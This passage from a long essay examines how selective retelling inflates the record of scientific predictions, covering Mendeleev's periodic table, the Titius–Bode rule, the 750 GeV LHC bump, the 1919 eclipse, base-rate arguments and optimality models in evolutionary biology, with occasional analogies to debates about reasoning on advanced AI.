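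Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober explain the value of prediction by the danger of overfitting, which means fitting a theory so closely to past data that it also fits their random errors. They imagine Penny Predictor, who builds a theory from half of the data and correctly predicts the rest, and Annie Accommodator, who builds hers after seeing all of it. Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, but Annie may have. For some theories, statisticians can check this directly with a formula by Hirotugu Akaike. It estimates how well a model will predict new data by taking the logarithm of the probability that its best-fitting version gives to the existing data, then subtracting the number of adjustable parameters. A model with ten parameters therefore has to fit better than one with three by more than seven on the logarithmic scale to score higher. Who predicted what matters only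 when we cannot calculate these scores for both theories, because Penny's success then gives us evidence about overfitting that we cannot get another way.

The history of science has not settled the dispute, and evidence of how scientists weighed predictions would not prove how they should have weighed them. The historian Stephen Brush found that physicists assessing general relativity gave the bending of light no extra weight for being a new prediction. He did find that scientists gave extra weight to Dmitri Mendeleev's predictions of the properties of elements missing from his periodic table, but Worrall and the chemist and philosopher Eric Scerri dispute even that case. *State of the field*, a survey of the debate, describes how scholars have re-evaluated the key examples without agreeing on whether scientists treated new predictions as special.

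Hitchcock and Sober's account is most helpful for theories that outsiders cannot easily inspect, and it clarifies the disagreement between Ngo and Yudkowsky over advance predictions. Physicists could verify that relativity contained nothing they could adjust to fit Mercury's motion. People can adjust verbal arguments, for instance by changing what counts as an agent or a goal, and nobody can count those adjustments and penalize the argument for them. Outsiders therefore have good reason to ask, as Ngo did, what the people making such an argument predicted before they knew the answer.

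## How selective retelling inflates the record of scientific prediction

Correct advance predictions are weak evidence for a method unless someone has also counted the incorrect ones, and popular histories of science rarely count those. Readers therefore hear mostly about predictions that came true and overestimate how often predictions succeed. This is survivorship bias, a form of selection bias, which arises when the cases people hear about are not a fair sample of all cases. It can distort the record of a scientist, a rule or a whole field.

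### Mendeleev's full list

In 1869 Dmitri Mendeleev published a periodic table that arranged the known elements by atomic mass, with chemically similar ones in the same column and gaps where no known element fitted. In 1871 he described three of the missing elements in detail, calling them eka-boron, eka-aluminium and eka-silicon after the elements above them. Chemists discovered all three within 15 years and named them scandium, gallium and germanium. Mendeleev had predicted atomic masses of 44, 68 and 72, and the modern values are 45.0, 69.7 and 72.6.

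Textbooks usually tell only this part of the story. *Where Mendeleev was wrong* (Lente, 2019) lists 24 elements that Mendeleev predicted over 35 years. Chemists eventually found ten of them. The table groups all 24 by where they fell.

| Group | Predicted | Found | Elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described in detail in 1871 | 3 | 3 | Scandium, gallium, germanium |
| Other gaps among the heavier elements | 7 | 7 | Technetium, rhenium, polonium, astatine, francium, actinium, protactinium |
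| Around the rare earths | 6 | 0 | Eka-molybdenum, eka-niobium, eka-cadmium, eka-iodine, eka-caesium, an inert gas |
| Other light elements | 8 | 0 | Ether, coronium, eka-cerium, five without names |

Mendeleev never found a place for the rare earths, a group of very similar metals. Stewart (2018) explains in *Mendeleev's predictions* that Mendeleev kept the same pattern of columns where these metals belonged, and so left gaps that no element could fill. His strangest predictions were two elements lighter than hydrogen, which he proposed in 1904. One was the ether, which he treated as an inert gas with a mass of 0.17, although Michelson and Morley's experiment had found no sign of the ether seventeen years earlier. He proposed the other, coronium, to explain a green line in the light of the Sun's outer atmosphere, which actually comes from iron that has lost many of its electrons.

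Eric Scerri, in a comment on Oxford University Press's blog, counts 18 elements that Mendeleev predicted, of which chemists discovered nine. Stewart quotes Scerri's verdict that a success rate of half is "clearly not outstanding", but disagrees. Stewart counts eight successes and treats five of the rare-earth failures as one repeated mistake. He excludes the ether and coronium because Mendeleev's reasoning about them had no connection to the properties of any known element. Mendeleev's success rate is 100 per cent in the textbooks, 89 per cent by Stewart's count, 50 per cent by Scerri's and 42 per cent by Lente's.

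Stewart is right that five failures with one cause are not five independent pieces of evidence, but he counts each success separately even though the successes also had a common cause, the structure of the table. A chemist in 1871 could not have known which gaps lay in the faulty region. Unlike the textbook version, the full list of predictions shows that Mendeleev did best when he interpolated between well-studied neighbours and failed completely when he predicted elements lighter than hydrogen, where he had neighbours on only one side.

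Mendeleev's corrections of other chemists' measurements had a mixed record too. Chemists had given beryllium a mass of 14 and uranium 120. He changed these to 9.4 and 240 to make the elements fit his table, and was nearly right both times. He also lowered the mass of tellurium so that it would come before iodine, and later suggested that samples of tellurium contained a heavier, undiscovered element. But tellurium is heavier than iodine, as the measurements had shown.

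Scerri and Worrall (2001) re-examined the three famous discoveries in *Prediction and the Periodic Table* and found little support for the standard story about their role. One reason to doubt that story is that about as many predictions failed as succeeded. If successful predictions had mattered most to chemists, the failures should have troubled them more than they did.

### A rule that was right twice

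The Titius–Bode rule, which gave Le Verrier his starting distance for Neptune, had a perfect record for several decades. Johann Titius and Johann Bode published it in the 1760s and 1770s. It gives a planet's distance from the Sun, in multiples of the Earth's distance, as

a = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

where n is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars, 4 for Jupiter and 5 for Saturn. Mercury needs a special exception, with a distance of 0.4. The rule fits these six planets well, but that was accommodation, since astronomers already knew their distances.

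The next planet out, with n equal to 6, should have been at 19.6. In 1781 William Herschel discovered Uranus, whose distance is 19.2. The rule also had an empty place at 2.8, between Mars and Jupiter, and in 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres at 2.77. Anyone assessing the rule in 1802 would have found two advance predictions, both correct to within about 2 per cent. The following planet should then have been at 38.8, but Neptune is at 30.1. (Pluto's average distance is 39.5, so a determined defender could rescue the rule by skipping a planet.)

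Nobody had a good physical reason to expect such a rule to hold. People had been looking for numerical patterns in the planets for centuries. Johannes Kepler had tried to derive their spacing from five regular solids nested inside one another. If enough people propose patterns, one of them may well pass two tests by luck, and astronomers will remember and use that one.

### Papers about a particle that did not exist

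In particle physics one can sometimes count the forgotten proposals as well. On 15 December 2015 the ATLAS and CMS experiments at the LHC reported more photon pairs than expected with a combined energy of about 750 GeV. A new particle six times as heavy as the Higgs boson could have produced them. Strumia (2016) counted 10 papers about the signal by the next day, 101 by Christmas Day and 263 by 1 March. By August physicists had posted about 500, according to *And so to bed for the 750 GeV bump* (Commissariat, 2016). Physics Today's *Prospective particle disappears in new LHC data* (2016) reports that neither experiment found a significant excess in the new results presented that month, although CMS had collected nearly four times as much data as in all of 2015.

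The signal had looked convincing. Resonaances' *After the hangover* (2016), a post on a particle theorist's blog, puts the chance of a random bump that large at that energy at about 1 in 10,000 in the ATLAS data, and 1 in 100,000 in all the data from both experiments combined. But a bump at any other energy would have drawn just as much interest, and the chance of one that large somewhere in ATLAS's photon-pair data was a few per cent. A physicist commenting on the post added that the experiments had published more than a thousand other sets of measurements. If each had a 2 per cent chance of containing a bump like this, about 20 of them would.

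The physicist Matt Strassler points out that the evidence for the 750 GeV signal was about as strong as the first hint of the Higgs boson in December 2011. Some physicists called the Higgs hint firm evidence, while he put the odds at 50-50. Their confidence now looks like insight because the hint turned out to be real, but the same confidence about the 750 GeV signal would have been a mistake.

Theorists had proposed many different particles to explain the signal, so most of the papers would have been wrong even if it had been real. One or two might have described the particle correctly. Popular histories could then have included the story of how theorists worked out its nature within days, and few people would have heard about the other papers.

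Counting these papers as 500 failed predictions would be unfair, though. The theorists were mostly explaining what the signal could be if it was real, and many knew it might not be. Strumia's review, *Interpreting the 750 GeV digamma excess* (2016), concluded that the excess "could be everything, including nothing." He later added a note calling his own discussion "a disproportionate amplification of a quantum fluctuation". Resonaances also defends the theorists, on the grounds that they had waited 30 years for a clue to new physics and this one was unusually clean.

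Physicists call such a rush of papers "ambulance chasing". Backović (2016), in *A Theory of Ambulance Chasing*, built a mathematical model of it. He treated the number of papers on any day as random, with an average that declines as people lose interest and run out of ideas. If the average falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of days since the announcement, the expected total after T days is

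N(T) = a × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T)

This total grows like a logarithm, more and more slowly but without ever stopping. Backović added a second adjustable number, b, which stretches or compresses the time scale. In another version, the daily average falls exponentially, so the total levels off. Both versions fitted nine bursts of papers that began between 2007 and 2015, including the one that followed a mistaken report of neutrinos travelling faster than light.

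Backović thought the first version was better for forecasting. Using the first 50 days of data on the 750 GeV signal, he predicted 271 ± 33 papers by 1 June 2016 and 304 ± 34 by 1 September. By August the total was about 500, far higher than he predicted. He had assumed no important announcement would come in the meantime, but in March the experiments released an update that made their results look more consistent with a real particle. The predicted and actual totals may also cover slightly different sets of papers. Still, the model fit nine bursts well after the fact but missed badly when Backović used it to predict.

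### What historians found about the 1919 eclipse

The bending of starlight is probably the most often retold successful prediction in modern physics. *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence* quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who points out that Einstein did not know the result when he developed his theory, but the experimenters knew what the theory predicted. The risk of bias had therefore shifted from Einstein to the experimenters.

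The usual story also leaves out Einstein's earlier prediction. In 1911, before he had finished general relativity, he calculated a deflection of starlight half as large as his later figure. Rain spoiled an attempt to measure it in Brazil in 1912, and the First World War disrupted another in 1914. If either had succeeded, astronomers would have found about twice the deflection he expected. His corrected figure would then have been an accommodation of a known result instead of a famous advance prediction.

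In 1919 the British astronomers discarded the results from one telescope in Brazil that favoured Newton, and historians and philosophers have argued over whether this was fair. In 1980 John Earman and Clark Glymour argued that the reasons for discarding them were weak, and that Arthur Eddington, who led the expedition to Príncipe, was already convinced of Einstein's theory. Many popular accounts then presented the result as a case of wishful thinking. The historian Daniel Kennefick replied that Eddington did not make the decision to discard the data. The Brazilian photographs belonged to a team from Greenwich under the Astronomer Royal, Frank Dyson, who was much less attached to relativity. When astronomers at Greenwich remeasured the discarded photographs with modern equipment in 1979, they obtained a deflection of 1.55 arcseconds, with an uncertainty of about 0.3. That agrees with Einstein's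 1.75 and disagrees with Newton's 0.87, so the decision to distrust the original measurement looks sound.

Brush found that physicists gave the light-bending prediction no extra weight for its novelty. Brush (1999), in *Why was Relativity Accepted?*, considers empirical success, social and psychological influences, and mathematical beauty as reasons for accepting Einstein's theories. He concludes that the first leading scientists to adopt special relativity, the earlier theory that did not cover gravity, did so for aesthetic and mathematical reasons. Brush (2010), in *Theory and Experiment in the Quantum-Relativity Revolution*, notes that some other hypothesis might have made the same successful prediction. This gives Mercury's orbit an advantage over the eclipse as evidence. Astronomers had spent more than half a century looking for other explanations of Mercury's motion, so by 1915 they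 knew how badly the alternatives did. In 1919 nobody had had much time to look for other explanations of the bending.

### From a record of successes to a rate of success

Bayes' rule shows how far a retold record can differ from the real one. Suppose theorists in some field make 1,000 predictions, of which 100 come true. Writers later retell 45 of the successes and 5 of the failures. Readers know of 50 predictions, and 90 per cent of those were correct, although only 10 per cent of all the predictions were. In symbols, with S for success, F for failure and R for "someone retells it":

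P(S | R) = P(R | S) P(S) / [P(R | S) P(S) + P(R | F) P(F)]

P(S | R) is the probability that a prediction succeeded, given that someone retells it. The probability of success, P(S), is 0.10, and the probability of failure, P(F), is 0.90. People retell 45 of 100 successes and 5 of 900 failures, so P(R | S) is 45/100 and P(R | F) is 5/900. Bayes' rule then gives P(S | R) = 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.005) = 0.90.

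In this example, writers are 81 times as likely to retell a success as a failure. If they were only 9 times as likely, a retold success rate of 90 per cent would mean that half of all predictions came true. With no bias, the true rate would also be 90 per cent. A ratio of 81 seems plausible, since hardly anyone outside particle physics could name one of the 500 papers about the 750 GeV signal. Nobody has measured the ratio for science in general, so we cannot tell from the famous cases alone how often theoretical predictions succeed.

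The "no miracles" argument in philosophy holds that the success of science would be a miracle if successful theories were not at least approximately true. In 2000, Colin Howson raised the related objection that the argument does not account for how rare true theories might be. He defended this objection against a later attempt to avoid it in *Exhuming the no-miracles argument* (2013). P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender made the same criticism.

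Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, explains the objection with a medical test that always detects a disease but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, testing 1,000 people will produce about one true positive and 50 false ones, so a person who tests positive has only about a 2 per cent chance of being ill. According to Dyck's *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, people in psychological studies most often answer 95 per cent, which would be right only if half the population had the disease. A successful prediction is like a positive test result, so even if false theories rarely make successful predictions, most successful theories could be false if true ones are rare enough.

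John Maynard Keynes, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought advance predictions seem impressive because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the evidence usually have some other ground for it. In his view, that ground makes the hypothesis more probable to begin with, and people wrongly credit the timing. If he was right, a successful prediction from a theory with little independent support deserves much less trust than one from a theory that already had plenty.

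Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann answered Howson in 2018 by looking at a whole field instead of one successful theory. They start with the share of tested theories in the field that made successful predictions, and use it as the probability that a new theory from that field will succeed. Let k be the highest probability that a false theory succeeds. A new theory can succeed by being true or by being false and lucky, so its probability of success is at most P(true) + k. Rearranging this gives

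P(true) ≥ P(success) − k

If success is common enough in a field, the base rate of true theories cannot be very small. For example, suppose 20 per cent of a field's theories succeed, and that true theories always succeed while false ones succeed 5 per cent of the time. Then about 16 per cent of all its theories are true, as are about 79 per cent of the successful ones. A field's successes can therefore be good evidence even if its success rate is low, as long as that rate is well above what false theories would achieve by luck.

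Dawid and Hartmann also compare theories to lottery tickets that each have a one-in-a-million chance of winning. If the organizers sell a million tickets, a win is no sign of fraud. But if they sell only ten and one of them wins, fraud becomes a serious possibility. Judging a successful theory likewise requires knowing how many theories people tried.

The reply is logically sound, but it depends on numbers that are hard to obtain. Magnus and Callender thought it "impossible to count up or even fairly sample all the theories" that scientists considered. Nyström answers that a rough range may be enough, which is true if the range comes from a fair sample. If researchers estimate the success rate from theories that people still remember, the bias they wanted to avoid returns through the estimate. Florian Boge raised another difficulty, that theories in a field may contradict one another. If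 they fall into ten incompatible groups, at most one group can be true. Nyström accepts this but notes that many incompatible theories could still succeed if false theories succeed more often than the argument assumes. In that case the success rate would still help people predict future successes, but it would be poor evidence of truth. (Boge also questioned whether a field's past success says anything about an untested theory, which matters most when choosing a track record for arguments about AI.)

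### Striking failures

Writers are also selective about which failures they retell. The ether appears in many histories because so many able physicists believed in it, and Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine" is famous because Szilard thought of the chain reaction a day later. Writers rarely repeat physicists' dismissals of perpetual motion machines, because those dismissals were correct. A reader who knows only the overturned claims may conclude that experts who call something impossible are usually wrong.

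Philosophers have generalized from failures like the ether in the "pessimistic induction", which holds that most past scientific theories turned out to be false, so today's probably will too. Supporters often rely on Larry Laudan's 1981 list of a dozen abandoned theories and entities. Mizrahi, in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, objects that Laudan chose his examples to make a point, so they cannot show that most theories fail. He cites Ludwig Fahrbach's finding that scientists had abandoned everything on the list more than a century ago, when they had done only about 5 per cent of all scientific work to date.

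People retell memorable successes and memorable failures and forget the dull cases of both, but the two kinds of selection do not cancel out. The forgotten cases include the failed 750 GeV papers and the thousands of routine calculations that engineers and astronomers get right every day. Whether the famous cases make theory look better or worse than it is depends on which forgotten cases we consider. Routine calculations closely resemble work that people have checked before, whereas bold theoretical claims are about something new. Among bold claims, forgotten failures are probably much more common than forgotten successes, because a bold claim that came true would be hard to forget.

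### Attempts at a fair sample

Mizrahi tried to replace hand-picked examples with random ones. He searched Oxford dictionaries of chemistry and physics and a companion to the history of science for the words "theory", "entity" and "posit", then drew 40 of the resulting 1,046 entries at random. He judged that scientists still accept 32, have abandoned 3 and are debating 5. In an earlier sample of theories, discussed on the philosophy blog Obscure and Confused (2015), he classed 15 per cent as abandoned, or 27 per cent including those under debate.

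The method avoids choosing examples to suit a conclusion, but the reference books it draws on are already selective. Dictionaries mainly explain terms scientists still use. They include some famous discarded ideas, such as the ether, but a theory that failed quickly and drew little attention is unlikely to have an entry. Many items in the sample, such as "ion pair" and "enzyme", are also not theories or predictions in the usual sense. With only 40 entries, sampling error alone means the true share of abandoned ones could be anywhere from about 2 to 20 per cent. The philosopher Brad Wray called Mizrahi's earlier samples preliminary and asked for more work of this kind.

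Some of Mizrahi's classifications are also doubtful. He lists "jumping genes" as debated, although biologists have accepted for decades that some stretches of DNA move around the genome. He lists the multiverse as debated in one sample and as a current posit in another. That second sample came from physics articles published since 1983, which mostly discuss current ideas. He compared the number of current ideas he found there, 42, with the 12 items on Laudan's list, but one philosopher compiled that list, and its length does not measure how many theories scientists have abandoned. Mizrahi's results undermine the claim that most theories in the reference books are dead, but they do not show how often new theories succeed.

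The research consultancy Arb instead scored the predictions of particular people. Holden Karnofsky commissioned the work to help him judge forecasts about AI. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-twentieth-century science fiction, because they had become famous for their stories and not for the accuracy of their forecasts. Arb's researchers collected about a third of the three men's nonfiction, searched it for predictions and had contractors score hundreds of them. Arb also paid readers a small reward for finding mistakes.

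Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time in their long-range predictions, most of which looked at least 30 years ahead, and Heinlein was right about 35 per cent of the time. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concluded that the three writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky was most impressed by Asimov, whose correct predictions were often detailed and far from obvious. Some of Heinlein's successes were much easier, such as his prediction that nobody would invent time travel.

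These percentages depend heavily on how the scorers read vague sentences. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. The scorers marked this wrong because they thought he meant travel for ordinary people, but a reader objected that he might have meant only that someone would go into space, which happened in 1961. The scorers had also accepted his forecast that a continent-wide electronic brain would control all aircraft as correct, but they agreed to change that score after the same reader complained.

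A success rate of 50 per cent is also hard to interpret without knowing how often other informed people would have been right about the same questions. Choosing writers for their fiction reduces selection bias but may not remove it, since readers might have lost interest in authors whose imagined futures soon looked absurd. The three men gave few reasons and no probabilities, so their record is better evidence about informed guesses than about predictions derived from a theory.

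## Predicting organisms as optimizers: the record of evolutionary biology

Evolutionary biology offers a better test of theory than science fiction does, because its predictions follow from stated premises and reviewers have counted how many failed. Its reasoning also resembles arguments about advanced AI. A biologist assumes that natural selection has made an animal good at something and works out what such an animal would do, much as Omohundro and Bostrom worked out what a capable machine would do.

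### How to build an optimality model

An optimality model predicts a trait or behaviour by calculating which available option maximizes some quantity. The biologist has to specify the options, the quantity and the constraints. For a bird that eats insects in scattered bushes, the options might be different lengths of time to spend in each bush. The ideal quantity would be fitness, roughly the number of descendants, but Illius and colleagues explain in *Evolution of the control of food intake* that fitness is hard to study directly. Foraging models therefore usually maximize a proxy, the rate at which the animal gains energy. The constraints include the bird's flying speed and the decline in insects as it eats them.

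In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov solved this problem with the marginal value theorem. If the bird has gained G(t) units of energy after t minutes in a bush, and flying to the next bush takes T minutes, it should leave when

G′(t) = G(t) / (T + t)

The left side is the rate at which the bird is gaining energy now, and the right side is its average rate over the whole trip, including the flight. The bird should stay while the current rate is higher. The theorem therefore predicts longer visits when bushes are farther apart. The theorem doesn't describe how the bird decides, and a bird following a simple rule of thumb could satisfy it.

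The best-known numerical success is a prediction of how long yellow dung flies copulate. Males wait around fresh cattle dung for females that come to lay eggs. A longer copulation displaces more of the sperm left by earlier males, but each extra minute gains less than the one before. In the model, copulation corresponds to time in the bush, and finding a female and guarding her while she lays correspond to the flight (*Optimality Explanations*). To measure the gains, Parker irradiated some males so that the eggs they fertilized did not hatch. He found that the last male to mate fertilized over 80 per cent of the eggs still to be laid, as he recalls in *How Soon Hath Time… A History of Two “Seminal” Publications* (2021). *Evolutionary insight from a humble fly* (Simmons, Parker and Hosken, 2020) gives the predicted copulation time as 42 minutes and the observed average as about 36.

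Parker had watched the flies before he modelled them, so this was not an advance prediction. But he measured the model's inputs separately and did not adjust them to produce 36 minutes, so the result resembles Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit. His model was wrong about the mechanism. It treated the female as a passive container, but later experiments showed that her own ducts move the sperm into storage. Simmons (2026), in *Thirty Years of the Biology of Spermatozoa*, reports that a model with active females predicts copulation times much better.

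One extension of the model shows that such models can fit opposite results, depending on their assumptions. Some flies mate away from dung. If males are equally likely to meet virgin females in both places, the model predicts shorter copulations away from dung. If males that mate elsewhere are using a different tactic and search for longer, it predicts longer copulations there. In experiments, copulations without dung present lasted 10 per cent longer. That agrees with the model, but a shorter time would have too, so the result is weak evidence for the model until someone measures how often males meet virgin females in each place.

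### Sons and daughters

Most animals produce about equal numbers of sons and daughters. If one sex became rare, its members would have more offspring on average, so parents who produced more of that sex would have more grandchildren. In 1967 William Hamilton explained an exception. In some tiny wasps, brothers and sisters mate where they hatch, before the daughters fly away. A mother who lays her eggs there alone gains nothing from having many sons, because they would only compete with one another to mate with their sisters.

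Suppose n mothers lay equal numbers of eggs in one place. One mother makes a fraction x of her eggs sons, while the others use a fraction y. Her expected success is proportional to

W = (1 − x) + x × [(1 − x) + (n − 1)(1 − y)] / [x + (n − 1)y]

Here 1 − x counts her daughters, and the rest is her sons multiplied by the number of females per male. A fraction is stable if no mother can do better by departing from it when everyone else uses it. Setting the slope of W with respect to x to zero, and then setting y equal to x, gives

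x = (n − 1) / 2n

Male wasps develop from unfertilized eggs, so inbreeding makes mothers more closely related to their daughters than to their sons. Allowing for this lowers the predicted share of sons slightly, to (n − 1)(2n − 1) / [n(4n − 1)].

| Mothers | Predicted sons, basic formula | Predicted sons, adjusted for wasps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 21% |
| 3 | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 40% | 38% |
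| 10 | 45% | 44% |
| Very many | 50% | 50% |

Wasps show the predicted trend. Females of *Nasonia vitripennis*, a parasitoid wasp that lays its eggs on fly pupae, produce mostly daughters when alone and a larger share of sons when other females are present. Edward Allen Herre found the same pattern among fig wasps in Panama in the 1980s. He could count the mothers because they usually die inside the fig where they lay their eggs. He also found that a species came closest to the predicted ratio at the numbers of mothers it most often encountered in nature.

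The theory predicts the trend better than the exact numbers. Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, show that biologists disagreed about how well it fit one set of *Nasonia* data. One book described "incredible precision", while another author saw "a great deal of scatter". The formula also predicts that a lone mother will have no sons, so a standard test of fit gives an infinite error if she has any. Biologists usually reply that she needs a few sons to fertilize her daughters, which is sensible, but whoever scores the theory then has to decide how to treat the exception.

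Steven Orzack and others also tested 12 strains of *Nasonia*, each bred from a single female. Most strains changed their sex ratios in the predicted direction when more females were present, but none matched the predicted pattern closely, and the strains differed from one another. Orzack and Elliott Sober concluded that natural selection had been an important influence on these sex ratios but had not made them optimal.

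### A verbal prediction that worked

Evolutionary biology also has a famous success that began as a verbal argument. In the 1970s the entomologist Richard Alexander asked what a eusocial mammal would be like, one that lived like termites in colonies where a few members breed and the rest work. He reasoned that termites can live this way because their nests are safe, easy to enlarge and close to plenty of food, and that a mammal could find such conditions underground. He described a burrowing rodent of the dry tropics that ate large tubers, lived in hard soil and had snakes as its main predators. After a lecture in Arizona in 1976, a mammal specialist in the audience told him this sounded like the naked mole rat of East Africa. In 1981 Jennifer Jarvis, who kept naked mole rats in South Africa, reported that each colony had a single breeding female.

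Alexander's success is encouraging for people who reason about AI in ordinary language, because he got several unusual details right at once without using equations. However, his claim was conditional, describing what a eusocial mammal would be like if one existed. He could also compare several groups of insects that had become eusocial independently, whereas people who reason about advanced AI have humans as their main example. Nobody has counted the hypothetical animals that biologists described but never found, so the case shows that a verbal argument of this kind can succeed but not how often.

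### What the reviews found

*Optimal foraging*, an early review, concluded that the available data supported simple models of feeding "reasonably well". Later reviewers had more studies and examined the numbers more closely. *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem* (Nonacs 2001) collected 26 studies that compared the time animals spent in a patch of food, or its equivalent, with the time the theorem predicted. The animals departed from the prediction in 23 of them. In 19 they usually stayed too long, in two they usually left too early, and in two they did both about equally often. Seven further studies also disagreed with the theorem, but Nonacs could not tell in which direction.

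Nonacs counted Parker's dung fly prediction among the 23 misses because the males stopped mating 14 per cent sooner than predicted, although biologists often present the result as a triumph. Both descriptions are fair, because the model was wrong but came within six minutes of the right answer, which is impressive given how many durations seem possible.

The direction of the errors matters more than their number, because imprecise measurement alone would have made animals seem to leave too early about as often as too late. Nonacs thought the theorem left out that a feeding animal may also be avoiding predators or looking for a mate, and that a hungry animal benefits more from food than a full one. He simulated animals that took such things into account, and they consistently stayed longer than the theorem predicted. Because the theorem treated energy as if it were fitness, animals that maximized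 survival or reproduction appeared to be making mistakes.

Diet models predict that when profitable prey is common enough, an animal will ignore less profitable prey entirely, however much of it there is. *Are great tits (Parus major) really optimal foragers?* reports an experiment in which great tits ate the more profitable prey 95 per cent of the time they met it. The birds often became choosier when the more profitable prey was plentiful, as the model predicts, but they never gave up the other prey completely.

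In 2001 Andrew Sih and Bent Christensen reviewed more than 130 studies of diet choice and found that the models usually worked for animals eating immobile prey, such as seeds or clams, but often failed for predators of mobile prey. *Increasing availability of palatable prey induces predator-dependence* reports two reasons they gave. Researchers often timed only how long a predator handled its prey after capture and left out the chase. Also, when prey can escape, a predator's diet depends more on what it can catch than on what it chooses. *Near-Optimal Foraging in the Pacific Cicada Killer* describes a case that fits this account. Cicadas rely on camouflage and rarely escape the wasps that hunt them, so they are effectively immobile, and the wasps' choices are close to optimal.

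Models of sperm competition have a similarly mixed record. Simmons reports good support for the prediction that species whose females mate with more males have larger testes. Other models predict how males should respond as the number of rivals at a single mating rises, and tests of these found an average effect indistinguishable from zero. Parker and his colleagues designed those models for fish that release sperm into the water together, but many of the tests used animals with internal fertilization. As with diet, the theory did worst where researchers applied it to animals that did not meet its assumptions.

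### The charge of storytelling

In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked what they called the adaptationist programme. They argued that biologists split an organism into separate traits and invented an advantage for each, then invented another when the first failed. Some traits may have no function of their own. Their example was the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces left where a dome rests on arches. Artists filled these spaces with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had designed the building around the mosaics. UC Santa Cruz course notes call the attack a caricature of how adaptationists work, but credit it with forcing the field to examine its methods.

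One reply was that biologists take for granted that selection has shaped a trait and use optimality models to test their ideas about the constraints and trade-offs involved, not to prove that animals are optimal. A failed prediction then reveals a missing constraint, as the failures with mobile prey did. This is a reasonable way to learn about foraging, but it never tests the assumption of optimality. Le Verrier likewise took Newton's law for granted when he looked for Vulcan. Nonacs and Dill replied instead that optimal foraging theory produces several competing hypotheses that researchers can test. They thought "satisficing", the idea that animals settle for good enough, was the theory that made no testable predictions.

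Orzack and Sober wanted to test the assumption of optimality itself. They distinguished three claims about a trait. The first, that selection played some part in its evolution, is almost always true. The second is that selection was an important cause. The third is that selection was the only important cause and made the trait locally optimal, meaning the best of the options available to that population. They defined adaptationism as the view that most traits above the molecular level are optimal in this sense. They added that critics who called this view untestable would have to say the same of the rival view that several forces matter, since stories about chance and constraint are just as easy to invent.

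Orzack and Sober proposed a test with two requirements. The model's numerical prediction must match the data by ordinary statistical standards, and individuals must not differ in how well they fit it. The second requirement matters because a population can match the optimum on average even if none of its members does. They looked at hundreds of published tests and found only two sets of studies that allowed both checks. One was the work on *Nasonia*, and the other was on digger wasps, which either dig a nest or enter one that another wasp has dug. In New Hampshire, the mix of digging and entering matched the prediction, and the females did not differ significantly in the mix they used. The same model failed for a population in Michigan.

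Orzack and Sober thought 40 or 50 studies of this quality could settle the matter, and that adaptationism would be right if, say, 45 out of 50 traits proved optimal. Their strict standard prevents the common mistake of concluding from a correct prediction of direction that selection has produced the best available design, when the prediction supports only the claim that selection matters. *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* argues for separating optimality models from adaptationism, so that biologists can use them without assuming that selection is the only important influence on evolution.

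The same distinction applies to AI. Evidence that training pushes a system towards higher reward does not show that the system is close to a perfect optimizer, and some arguments about advanced AI rely on the stronger claim.

### Bacteria and the price of a molecule

Yudkowsky could name few advance predictions of expected utility theory, but Wentworth offered one. He had claimed that bacteria do not waste energy converting a nutrient back and forth, and he extended this claim to a cell's whole metabolism. He predicted that at any moment one could assign a value to every chemical in the cell such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. He had seen no data on this and asked readers to treat it as an advance prediction.

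Biologists had already been testing a closely related idea with a method called flux balance analysis. They list a cell's known reactions and the limits on what it can take in, then compute the combination of reaction rates that gives the fastest growth. The solution always assigns each chemical a "shadow price", the extra growth that one more unit would allow. A reaction that turns more valuable chemicals into less valuable ones does not run in the optimal solution unless a constraint forces it to. Wentworth's values are essentially these shadow prices. His prediction therefore follows from the assumption that selection has made bacteria grow as fast as their chemistry allows, and biologists did not need utility theory to reach it.

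In 2002 Rafael Ibarra, Jeremy Edwards and Bernhard Palsson published a test of that assumption. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* grew more slowly on glycerol than the optimal rate their model had computed. They reasoned that it had not yet adapted to glycerol, so they kept transferring growing cultures to fresh glycerol for 40 days, or about 700 generations. The growth rate rose to the computed optimum, and it did so again when they repeated the experiment. This was a precise prediction, calculated from a list of reactions before evolution reached the optimum.

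Later work showed the limits of this result. In 2013 William Harcombe and colleagues found that the metabolism of ten populations of *E. coli* had moved slightly away from the predicted optimum over 50,000 generations on glucose. Seven populations that had evolved for 900 generations on lactate, a poorer food, had moved towards it. In both experiments the bacteria grew faster mainly by taking in food faster, whereas the model's optimum was defined by how efficiently they used each unit of food. Bacteria that started far from the optimum improved in both respects, so the model predicted them well, but those that started close to it had little efficiency left to gain.

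Wentworth's simplest example also has an exception. Researchers have found that *E. coli* growing slowly on scarce glucose runs two opposing reactions at once, in a loop that burns energy. Wentworth had predicted that anyone who investigated such an anomaly would probably find the organism using the energy for something biologists had not yet understood, and said that finding nothing would count heavily against the theory. The loop may, for example, help the cell respond quickly when more food arrives. One critic thought this sounded like a way to keep the theory whatever happened. Wentworth's answer is fair in principle, because a search for a hidden function can fail. But unless someone says in advance how long to search, a defender can always ask for more time, as believers in Vulcan did through four eclipses.

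### Good at reproducing, or wanting to reproduce

These successes support the claim that selection produces behaviour that looks close to optimal in the environment where selection took place. They do not show whether selection produces a creature that wants what it was selected for. A wasp can adjust the sex ratio of her offspring without any idea of grandchildren. She responds to cues, such as contact with other females, that usually indicate how much competition her sons will face.

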